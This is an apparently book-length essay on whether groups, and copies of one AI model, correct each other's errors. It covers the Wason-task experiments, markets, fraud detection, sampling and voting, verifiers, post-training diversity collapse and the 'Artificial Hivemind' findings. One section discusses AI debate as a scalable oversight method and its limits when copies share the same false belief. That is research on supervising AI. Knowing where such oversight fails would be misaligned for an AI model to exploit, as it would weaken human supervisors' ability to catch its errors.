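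Parikh's results give some idea of how much models change between releases. He gave each model 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and scored how unusual its answers were compared with those of all the other models. Each extra bit in the score means the other models are half as likely to give the same answers. Within the GPT line, the score fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for one version of GPT-6.1, so the newer model's answers were more like other models' answers. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional, while some recent Claude models became less so. When he compared only models of the same tier, such as small models with small models, he found no clear overall trend across six developers.

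Models from the same family also shared particular habits. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the test, the model with the most similar unusual answers was a relative. General tendencies alone, such as how often a model avoids the most popular answer, would have produced only about 43 such matches.

The DeepSeek models show that a developer can change a model's answers considerably without retraining it from scratch. V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model but had different later training. They scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits respectively, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of the gap in scores came from V3.2 giving a wider range of answers, and the gap narrowed when Parikh reduced the randomness. The next generation, V4, moved most of the way back towards the other models.

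None of these answers is an error, however, because any tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree". Parikh's results show that successive models can answer differently, which is necessary for them to correct each other but not sufficient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that successive models correct each other.

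## Whether rivalry or difference of mind does the correcting

People from another generation, country or profession may correct a group's mistake because they think differently from its members. But a group can also catch mistakes because somebody gains by exposing them, as a defense lawyer gains by finding flaws in the prosecution's case.

These explanations make different predictions about similar minds with opposed interests, such as two copies of an AI model on opposite sides of a case. If institutions catch errors because their members think differently, the copies should overlook the same things. If institutions catch errors because their members are rivals, the copies should catch almost as many as two very different people would.

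Both explanations can be partly right, because to catch an error, someone must both look for it and be able to see it. Suppose 20 people might check a report. Their training lets them all see the same 60% of its errors but none of the rest. Another kind of training also reveals 60% of the errors, independently of which ones the first reveals. Each person has a 5% chance of checking the report if there is no reward and a 50% chance if there is one.

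| Group | Errors caught without a reward | Errors caught with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people with the same training | 38% | 60% |
| 10 people with each kind of training | 42% | 84% |

Mixing the training helps a great deal when many people check, but hardly at all when few do. The reward improves both groups, but no reward can get the similarly trained group above 60%.

### Groups that argue

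Psychologists call the card puzzle described earlier the Wason selection task. In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of people solved it when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Small groups would do worse than this if they just adopted the answer of any member who had solved it. If 20% of people solve the puzzle alone, a group needs six members to have a 74% chance of including one of them. If 10% do, it needs twelve members for a 72% chance.

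Trouche and colleagues used a different puzzle to study such discussions. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it depends on Linda, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her.

Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved this puzzle alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. The researchers also gave French 10-year-olds arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers.

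| Problem | Groups that succeeded when a member had been right alone | Groups that succeeded when nobody had been |
|---|---|---|
| Students, marriage puzzle | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Children, first problem | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Children, second problem | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Children, stamp-trading problem | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

The count of 11 out of 11 excludes one group that gave up the right answer after arguing that a widower, for instance, is neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried. Groups with a member who had the right answer may also have been more able in general. Even so, having one person who avoided the mistake made a large difference. In five of the student groups, that person convinced colleagues who had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

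This is evidence that difference does the correcting, but the difference involved was small. The students had to agree on one answer, so they had no opposed interests, and nobody had picked them for unusual backgrounds. Copies of an AI model can differ this much through random sampling alone. If a model solves a puzzle in 22% of its attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of four copies will solve it, but adding copies doesn't help with a puzzle the model never solves.

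The right answer spread because people could judge the reasons for it. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues showed people a written argument from an earlier participant who disagreed with them about a problem of the bat-and-ball type. People with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 18 of 40 cases, while people with the right answer switched in none of 35. When the researchers reworded the marriage puzzle so that the persuasive argument was no longer valid, the argument misled only one of 26 people. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups that could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers.

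### The argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Dan Sperber explain these findings with the argumentative theory, which holds that the main function of reasoning is to argue with other people. On this theory, people are lazy and one-sided when they produce reasons for their own opinions, but more demanding when they judge other people's reasons. A person alone mostly produces reasons, while each side in a dispute also has to evaluate the other's reasons. Mercier therefore expects more conflict between opinions to lead to better results.

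According to the theory, disagreement corrects errors, and two people with identical habits of mind can disagree if they have read different newspapers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* reports that discussion seems to help when people share incentives but disagree about something, and argue in an open-minded but somewhat adversarial way. The theory doesn't recommend complete opposition, however. A lawyer who will lose a fee by conceding has little reason to be open-minded, so courts leave the verdict to a judge or jury with no stake in the case.

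In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) studied the role of diversity in 500 online group discussions of the Wason task. Greater cognitive diversity, on each of three measures, was associated with more successful discussion. But one measure was group size, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who knows the answer even if its members think alike.

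Some philosophers accept that people reason best together but doubt that reasoning evolved for persuasion. They suggest it evolved so that members of a group could divide up the search for arguments and check each other's errors. This dispute about origins matters little here, since groups could reason well either way.

A more damaging criticism is that groups follow their most confident member, whether or not that person is right. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, and in seven of the 12 where it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues reply that in a multiple-choice test some people pick the right answer by luck and then have no argument to offer. In their student experiment, they counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. In four of the 11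 groups, the person who was right was not the most confident member, but still won the argument every time.

Four groups is a small sample, and on the stamp-trading problem the right answer won in only four of the seven groups where the most confident member was not the one who had it. So arguments seem to beat confidence more reliably when the proof is short and easy to follow.

Argument can also make a group's answers worse. In a study by Levin and Druyan, children discussed a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from speed of rotation, and more of them were wrong afterwards. Trouche and colleagues suggest that none of the children had the concept they needed, so the best available arguments favored the wrong answer, a problem that better arguing can't fix.

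### A market for a wrong answer

The experiments on discussion mostly leave out rivalry. Budescu and Maciejovsky (2004), in *The Effect of Monetary Feedback and Information Spillovers on Cognitive Errors*, added rivalry by turning the Wason task into a market. Their cards showed A, K, 2 and 7. The right choice was A and 7, and the tempting wrong choice was A and 2. Working alone, only 12.5% of the 392 students solved the task.

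Eight students then traded the four cards for 16 rounds of three minutes. Traders earned money only for each pair of correct cards they held at the end of a round, so anyone who understood the puzzle could profit by buying 7s cheaply from people who didn't. The researchers varied what the traders could learn.

| What the traders could learn | Which card the market valued more |
|---|---|
| Their earnings after each round | 7, the right card |
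| Only other people's bids and trades | 2, the tempting card |
| The same, with at most one of the eight told the answer | 2, the tempting card |
| The same, with two or four of the eight told the answer | 7, the right card |

The second row is strong evidence against rivalry as a complete explanation. These traders had opposed interests and were paid for being right, yet their prices reproduced the mistake that most of them had made alone. In five of the 16 markets nobody had solved the puzzle beforehand, and in another eight only one person had, so hardly anyone was in a position to earn the reward.

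Two informed traders were enough to make the market price more accurate, though the evidence for this is thin. The effect was significant only when the researchers combined the six markets with at least two informed traders and compared them with the other six. The price of the right cards averaged 44.8 units in the first group and 37.3 in the second. Most of the people in the market still stayed wrong, because the uninformed traders mostly failed to learn from the prices. Their bids looked the same as in markets where nobody knew the answer, and they earned an average of 419 units from their cards, compared with 1,124 for the informed traders.

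Among the traders who saw their earnings, 17% solved the puzzle before trading and 70% did afterwards. But the feedback came from the experimenters, who knew the right answer and paid accordingly. A company gets similar feedback when customers stop buying its product, but a philosophy department may never get any. The traders may also have learned which cards paid without understanding why, since the final test used the same puzzle.

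Later work partly answers that last doubt. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found that people learned to solve the puzzle as well in competitive auctions as in ordinary group discussion, and applied some of what they learned to new problems. They attribute this to payoff feedback and pooled information. In *Teams Make You Smarter* (Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues, 2010), teams of traders learned the solution faster than individual traders and needed less specific feedback. Competition therefore worked better when traders could also argue within teams.

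### Markets of traders without intelligence

A famous simulation seems to show that a market doesn't need clever participants, let alone ones who think differently. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. The markets still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

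In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that the restriction on losing trades isn't a rule of the market. An auctioneer can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but doesn't know what the good is worth to each buyer, so only the buyer can avoid overpaying. A trader who refuses every losing deal is therefore already partly rational. Without this restriction, markets of random traders were not efficient. Prices in the simulations also never settled down. Their typical standard deviation within a trading period was 8.5, compared with 1.7 in experiments with people.

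The objection is right about the restriction, although Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, still finds much of the explanation in market rules and structure. But even the original claim would have little bearing on error correction. Every program was given the good's exact value to it, and the market only had to match suitable buyers and sellers. Suppose that all the buyers overvalue a useless medicine by $30 because they believe the same advertisement. Random traders would exchange it efficiently at much too high a price, and nothing in the auction would reveal the mistake.

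### People who profit from exposing fraud

Corporate fraud is a better test, since the people who commit it want to hide it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007). Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, and auditors and the media 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, revealed only 6%. People with an official duty to look for fraud uncovered 35% of cases before a 2002 reform of corporate law and slightly more than half afterwards.

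In a later version, Dyck and colleagues (2009) say that access to information, money and reputation help to explain who detects fraud. A bookkeeper who sees the invoices every day can notice false ones that an auditor missed without thinking differently from the auditor. Rewards for reporting fraud against the government also influenced detection, without increasing frivolous lawsuits. The figures cover only frauds that somebody eventually found, so they can't show how many everyone missed.

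Short sellers have an even more direct reason to find fraud. They borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, so one who sells at $50 and buys back at $20 makes $30 a share before costs. In May 2002, the hedge fund manager David Einhorn announced that he was shorting Allied Capital and questioned its accounting. Its shares fell more than 10% the next day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later opened an investigation.

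Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, found that unusual short selling of companies that misrepresented their finances rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, especially when the misconduct was severe. Misconduct also tended to be discovered sooner when there was more short selling, though this may be because the easiest frauds to detect attract the most short sellers. Still, the correlation fits the view that people find more errors when they can profit from them.

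Short selling still depends on investors thinking differently. Thousands of them can look at the same accounts, and the few who doubt the accounts are the ones who sell short. The prospect of profit gives these doubters a reason to act and to publicize what they know. If every investor misread the accounts in the same way, there would be no doubters to reward.

### Credit for discoveries and pay for finding errors

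Scientists compete for credit, which normally goes to whoever makes a discovery first. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that this competition can lead scientists to divide their work sensibly even if they all have the same opinions. Suppose 40 identical scientists can each work on one of two treatments for a disease. They all agree that treatment A has a 60% chance of success and treatment B has a 20% chance, however many people work on each. Either success would bring the same credit, and everyone working on a treatment is equally likely to succeed first.

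If all 40 scientists choose treatment A, each has a 1.5% chance of the credit, and anyone who moves to B alone would have a 20% chance. Scientists therefore keep moving to B until 30 work on A and 10 on B, when each has a 2% chance. If the treatments succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises from 60% to 68%. Rivalry has led people with identical beliefs to do different things, and copies of an AI model could divide their work in the same way. But if all 40 had wrongly believed that B had no chance, none of them would have moved.

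The race for credit gives people less reason to check work that others have already published. Large replication projects show how much checking was left undone. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. In the project by Klein and colleagues described earlier, 15 of 28 findings held up. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% of its repetitions of biomedical experiments succeeded, depending on the criterion.

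These projects are some of the best evidence that similar minds can find each other's errors, although a failed repetition doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the second result can be a fluke too. Most of the people who repeated the psychology studies were psychologists with much the same training as the original researchers. They succeeded because they had a reason to collect new data and could publish the result either way. But they followed the original methods closely, so a questionnaire that measured the wrong thing the first time did so again.

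Another approach is to pay people to look for errors. The ERROR program, which started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers to examine influential published papers and adds a bonus if they find mistakes. A bonus alone might not be enough. If a thorough check takes 50 hours and one paper in 20 contains a serious error, a $2,000 bonus averages $100 a check, or $2 an hour. A fee makes it worthwhile to check papers that are probably fine.

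### When a group also needs different beliefs

A reward makes people search only where they think they might find something. Suppose it costs $50,000 to test an unpopular theory, and proving it right would earn $1 million. If every scientist gives it a 1% chance, the expected reward is $10,000 and nobody tests it, even if the theory is true. If one scientist in 50 gives it a 10% chance, that person expects $100,000 and runs the test. The others learn the result too, without having to change their own estimates first.

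The philosopher Kevin Zollman has studied how groups lose this variety of belief. In his models, scientists repeatedly choose between an established treatment and a new one whose value is uncertain. Each uses whichever seems better, shares the results with some of the others, and revises their beliefs based on the results they see. If a good new treatment has unlucky early results, everyone may drop it, and nobody then collects the data that would have corrected the mistake.

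In a simplified version, the old treatment works for half of patients and the new one for 60%. Five teams each try the new treatment on ten patients, and a team abandons it if fewer than half of the patients it knows about recover.

- If all five teams pool their results, they judge by the same 50 patients. There is about a 6% chance that fewer than half recover, and then everyone gives up.
- If each team sees only its own ten patients, it has about a 17% chance of giving up. But all five give up only about once in 8,000 times, so somebody almost always continues and can later show the others that the treatment works.

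Sharing everything makes the average team more accurate but the whole group more likely to get stuck. Zollman found the same trade-off in his models, where well-connected scientists learned faster but agreed on the worse option more often. Stubbornness could also prevent scientists from abandoning a good idea, but a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected took too long to agree.

The five teams in this example have identical minds and differ only in the patients they have seen. Copies of an AI model with separate records could preserve a good idea in the same way. But separate records would not help if training had already made every copy certain that the new treatment was useless.

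### Copies of one model on opposite sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which to believe. The proposal depends on rivalry between identical minds, and on the assumptions that each copy can find the flaws in the other's argument and that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

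Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers assigned one to each debater. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. When another AI model judged, the figures were 76% and 48%.

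Much of this gain probably came from information rather than opposition, because the debaters could quote passages that the judges had never seen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues separated the two effects in another experiment that year. Debate beat a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, so an opponent did help. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over a judge who answered alone. Both experiments used models far weaker than current ones, so their percentages may no longer apply.

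Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for a copy collective, in which nearly every copy believes the same false answer. Assigning sides has one advantage over ordinary discussion here. If a question has two possible answers and each copy has to defend one, at least one copy will argue for the truth even if none believes it. That copy may find evidence it would not otherwise have looked for, but only if the right answer is one of those assigned and the model can recognize evidence for it. A judge running on the same weights may still find the familiar mistake more convincing.

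## How much copies of one model differ from each other

Copies of one model can differ in their instructions, as when they argue opposite sides of a question. They can also differ because of random sampling, different prompts or documents, or having seen each other's answers. Any of these differences might change the error that all the copies share, or only the scatter around it. As the example of the careless judges showed, more scatter doesn't by itself make a group's average more accurate.

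### Averaging estimates from copies

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of their error copies of one model share on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 models with publicly available weights. Copies in the same team had the same prompt and could not see each other's answers. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2 and one 100 times too low has an error of −2.

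Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that problem, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to one answer. In the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in errors, so two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 answers with uncorrelated errors. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy, and by 5.4% at most. If the copies' errors had been just as large but equally likely to be too high or too low on each problem, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

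The copies shared a source of error, but otherwise their errors were about as independent as random sampling can make them. After the researchers removed the shared part, the errors of two copies in a team had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching near two million. This pattern explained only 17% of the shared error in the median model, so most of the shared error was specific to individual problems. The researchers also adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to problems whose answers they knew. The adjustment removed each model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but not its problem-specific errors.

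These results may not apply to the best current models. Eleven of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion weights, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it. The models were also bad at the task. Depending on the model, a single answer was off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the problems.

There is no matched human baseline either. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research in which people's judgements of size also drift towards the middle of the range, so a human crowd might share some of this error. The closest human figure so far is the correlation of more than 0.8 between casino players' paired guesses, entered at the same time, but that was measured across many people answering one question, while the model figure comes from one model answering many.

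The correlation also depends on the questions. On 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73. Using thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b instead of one reduced the error on these questions by 21.7%, but the median reduction across models was only 2.1%.

### Raising the temperature

Users can make copies differ more by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.4, these become 89% and 11%, and at very high temperatures both approach 50%. A higher temperature therefore weakens the model's preference at each step but never reverses it.

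Fortuna and Bertalanič retested four of their models at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers within a team more than four times as spread out, but their results rule out a change of more than about 1% in the error of a team of ten. The shared error fell slightly, but the extra noise roughly cancelled that improvement.

### Finding one right answer among many

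Random sampling is much more useful when one right answer is enough and somebody can recognize it. Suppose a user asks for a factor of 8,633 other than 1 and the number itself. A fifth of the copies give 89, which is right, half give 83, and the rest give various other wrong numbers. The average of these answers is useless, and a vote among many copies returns 83. But with ten copies there is an 89% chance that at least one gives 89, and dividing 8,633 by 89 confirms that it is a factor.

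*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the voting method, in which a model attempts a problem several times and the most common final answer is used. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared voting with coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. Their data come from small, older models.

| Model and test | Attempts per problem | One attempt right | Vote right | At least one attempt right |
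|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting improved on a single attempt in every row, so copies do correct some of each other's mistakes. In more than half of the competition problems that voting got right, most attempts were wrong. The wrong attempts gave many different answers, so the right answer could win with a minority of the votes, which can't happen on a question with only two options.

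Voting stopped improving much after about 64 attempts on these problems, while coverage kept rising. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found the same pattern. Coverage came close to 100%, but the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving before 100 attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model solved 52% of the easy and medium problems when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled 16 answers to each problem, at least one answer was right for 90% of the problems.

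A user can benefit from high coverage only with a good way to check answers, such as a test suite for code or a program that verifies proofs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows how an imperfect checker limits the result. If a share p of attempts is right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

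ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

For example, suppose 5% of attempts are right and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Only 32% of the accepted answers are right, no matter how many copies try. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, 83% are right.

More attempts can even lower accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used a trained model, called a verifier, to choose the best solution from a pool. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

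### When every copy gives the same wrong answer

Without a checker, users can treat disagreement between copies as a warning. The 2022 paper on voting found that a model's answers were more often right when its attempts agreed. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test on hard science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its attempts agreed.

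*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 15 further attempts. A method that detects errors by measuring disagreement between attempts scored 0.46 on self-consistent mistakes and 0.88 on other mistakes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging, voting and checking for disagreement all fail on self-consistent mistakes because the copies all give the same wrong answer.

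### Prompts and personas

A prompt can tell one copy to answer as an expert mathematician and another as a careful logician. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared such personas with a mixture of three models on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The table gives the best accuracy that each kind of group reached with up to 16 members. For single-model groups, this accuracy is an average over the three models.

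| Group | Voting | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, same prompt | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Personas improved accuracy by about half a point when all the members ran on one model, but by more than five points when the models also differed. Two members that differed in both ways did slightly better than 16 identical ones. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion weights. The mixture may have done better than the average model partly because it included the best of the three.

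Yang and colleagues also estimated how many distinct lines of reasoning each group produced, by measuring how similar its members' texts were. On one test, when members voted on the answer, giving the copies personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Mixing different models raised the number only to 1.25 but accuracy to 83.8%. Personas therefore changed what the copies wrote more than they changed the mistakes the copies made. This fits the earlier result that asking models for unconventional code had little effect on whether their programs failed together.

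Instructions about method may help more than personas. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a team of five different models its own procedure, such as setting upper and lower bounds or starting from a similar, known quantity. The team's error fell by 4.6%, and the shared error also fell. But the improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having run six prompt experiments. In another of these experiments, members listed the factors to multiply and left the arithmetic to a calculator. This increased the team's error by 0.54 powers of ten because the models had chosen bad factors.

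Mixing models was the more reliable change. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of only one of those models, but they did no better than a team made only of the best one.

### Different documents and tasks

A copy can correct another copy's mistake if its context contains something the other copy didn't have. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can usefully check its own output. A checker that can compare several attempts sees where they conflict, and it can spend all its effort on one doubtful claim. It can also bring in new evidence by looking up a source or repeating a calculation. People can also give it a checklist of things that every attempt might have left out.

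*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI systems that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the final version. When a check indicated an error, the error was real 93% of the time. Many mistakes still passed the checks, and the systems fixed only about half of the mistakes they found.

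New evidence helps less if a second copy misreads it in the same way as the first. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), AI systems wrote engineering simulations and their own tests. In 28.5% of the failed submissions, the program and the calculation it was tested against shared an error or unchecked assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property when it wrote the program and again when it worked out the expected test result.

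*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to overlook their own mistakes than those of other models. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including some of their own. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily, even after the researchers adjusted for how convincing each model's errors generally were.

Mistakes can also persist when the documents change. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applicants, such as which deposits count as large. The researchers made two sets of bank documents for the same question, with the same correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get the second set wrong after an error on the first as after a right answer. For the other models, the ratio was between 3.0 and 6.8.

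Toles and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from false beliefs in the model rather than chance. The ratios show that errors recur on the same questions, but differences in difficulty alone would produce this pattern. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of error on the hardest fifth of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest. The ratio is then about 5.7, even if each attempt at a hard question goes wrong in a different way. Human loan officers might also have high ratios, but nobody gave them the same questions.

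### Discussion between copies

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, copies in teams of five read each other's answers and revised their own over two further rounds. Disagreement fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared hardly changed. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with the same number on half or more of the problems.

Discussion made the teams only slightly more accurate. The average error of a single copy was 2.281 powers of ten. Combining the answers of five copies reduced it to 2.251, and discussion reduced it further to 2.233. The final error was 2.1% lower than a single copy's, but it required fifteen times as many generated answers.

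Even that small gain may not have come from exchanging answers. In a second round of experiments, copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as copies that saw each other's. The copies that saw each other's answers still converged, although they were told in their prompt that consensus was not the goal. Because of a software fault, some copies saw a misread version of another's answer, but excluding the affected teams didn't change these results.

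People in the live-event experiment described earlier did seem to reduce their shared error through discussion. They may have known different things, whereas the copies in each team shared the same weights and prompt.

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether groups of different models gain more from discussion than groups of copies do. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in groups of three to forecast the outcomes of 202 yes-or-no questions. Each member made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and then updated its own. The researchers scored the groups by log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong forecasts, so lower scores are better.

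| Group | Background information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split between members | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Split between members | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models gained about 4% from discussion, while groups of copies gained nothing and may have become slightly worse. Schneider and Schramm tested each row of their results separately, so a significant result in one row and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. A rough calculation from their published figures, treating the groups as independent, gives some support for a difference. When all members had the same information, the effects of discussion differed by 0.040, with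 a standard error of about 0.016. When the information was split, they differed by 0.030, with a standard error of about 0.027, which could easily be chance.

The study can't show whether copies benefit from pooling separate knowledge, because the background information didn't improve the forecasts to begin with. If each copy had read a different confidential report, discussion might have helped much more.

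### How post-training narrows a model's answers

Copies differ less after post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and compared their meanings. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after it, although the wording often became more varied.

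Olmo 3's post-training usually has three stages. The model imitates example answers, then learns which of two answers is better, and finally gets rewards for good answers. In the version trained to reason at length, the first stage alone removed 62% of the variety, probably because only two other models had written the examples. In the version trained to answer directly, the first stage removed 38% and the second another 23%. Models that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the variety.

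Some of this narrowing is an improvement, because the model stops giving wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, the original model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, and the reasoning version was right 93% of the time. With 16 attempts, both found the right answer on at least 94% of the problems. Only 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions.

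Narrowing a model's range of answers is a problem when it favors a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time, and post-training shifts these to 95% and 5%. If the most common answer is right, a single copy becomes much more reliable. If the alternative is right, the chance that at least one of ten copies gives it falls from 99% to 40%.

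Some evidence suggests that training can make a model's attempts at a problem less varied. Karouzos and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. In one, by Dang and others, training on examples made a model more likely to solve reasoning problems on its first attempt but less likely to solve them at least once in many attempts. In the other, by Yue and others, models without reward training did better than models with it when both could make many attempts.

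Users can't easily restore the lost variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning version answer without its usual written reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the final answers were no more varied. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights.

Copies of a larger model may differ less from each other. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared models with up to 72 billion weights before and after post-training, by asking each for stories that begin "Once upon a time". Post-training made the stories much more alike, and under most ways of prompting, the larger post-trained models produced less varied stories than the smaller ones. A story has no right answer, so this doesn't show that copies of a larger model share more errors. But in the 2025 research on self-consistent mistakes, larger models made them at least as often as smaller ones.

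## The spread of model answers compared with the spread of human answers

Copies of one model tend to give similar answers, partly because post-training narrows their range. But different people also give similar answers to the same question. If 100 people wrote a metaphor about time, quite a few would probably compare it to a river. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's answers with human answers to the same question before they can say that the model's are unusually alike, and some of the best-known research on the subject doesn't include any human answers.

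### Measuring the spread

Researchers can simply count one-word answers. For longer texts they usually rely on an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of answers gives one score for the whole pool.

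Another method is to sort the answers by their main idea. Simply counting the ideas would give one person's idea the same weight as an idea shared by half the group, so researchers often calculate the effective number of ideas instead. This number is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of answers that contain a given idea. Three equally common ideas give 3. Eleven ideas give only 1.7 if one accounts for 90% of the answers and the other ten for 1% each.

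AI-written answers can each cover more themes than human answers and still differ less from one another. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The AI-written answers mentioned a median of four themes each, and the human answers only one. But the average similarity was 0.535 among the AI-written answers and 0.347 among the human ones.

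A similarity score also has no natural scale. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models, from the same developer, wrote the same motto word for word.

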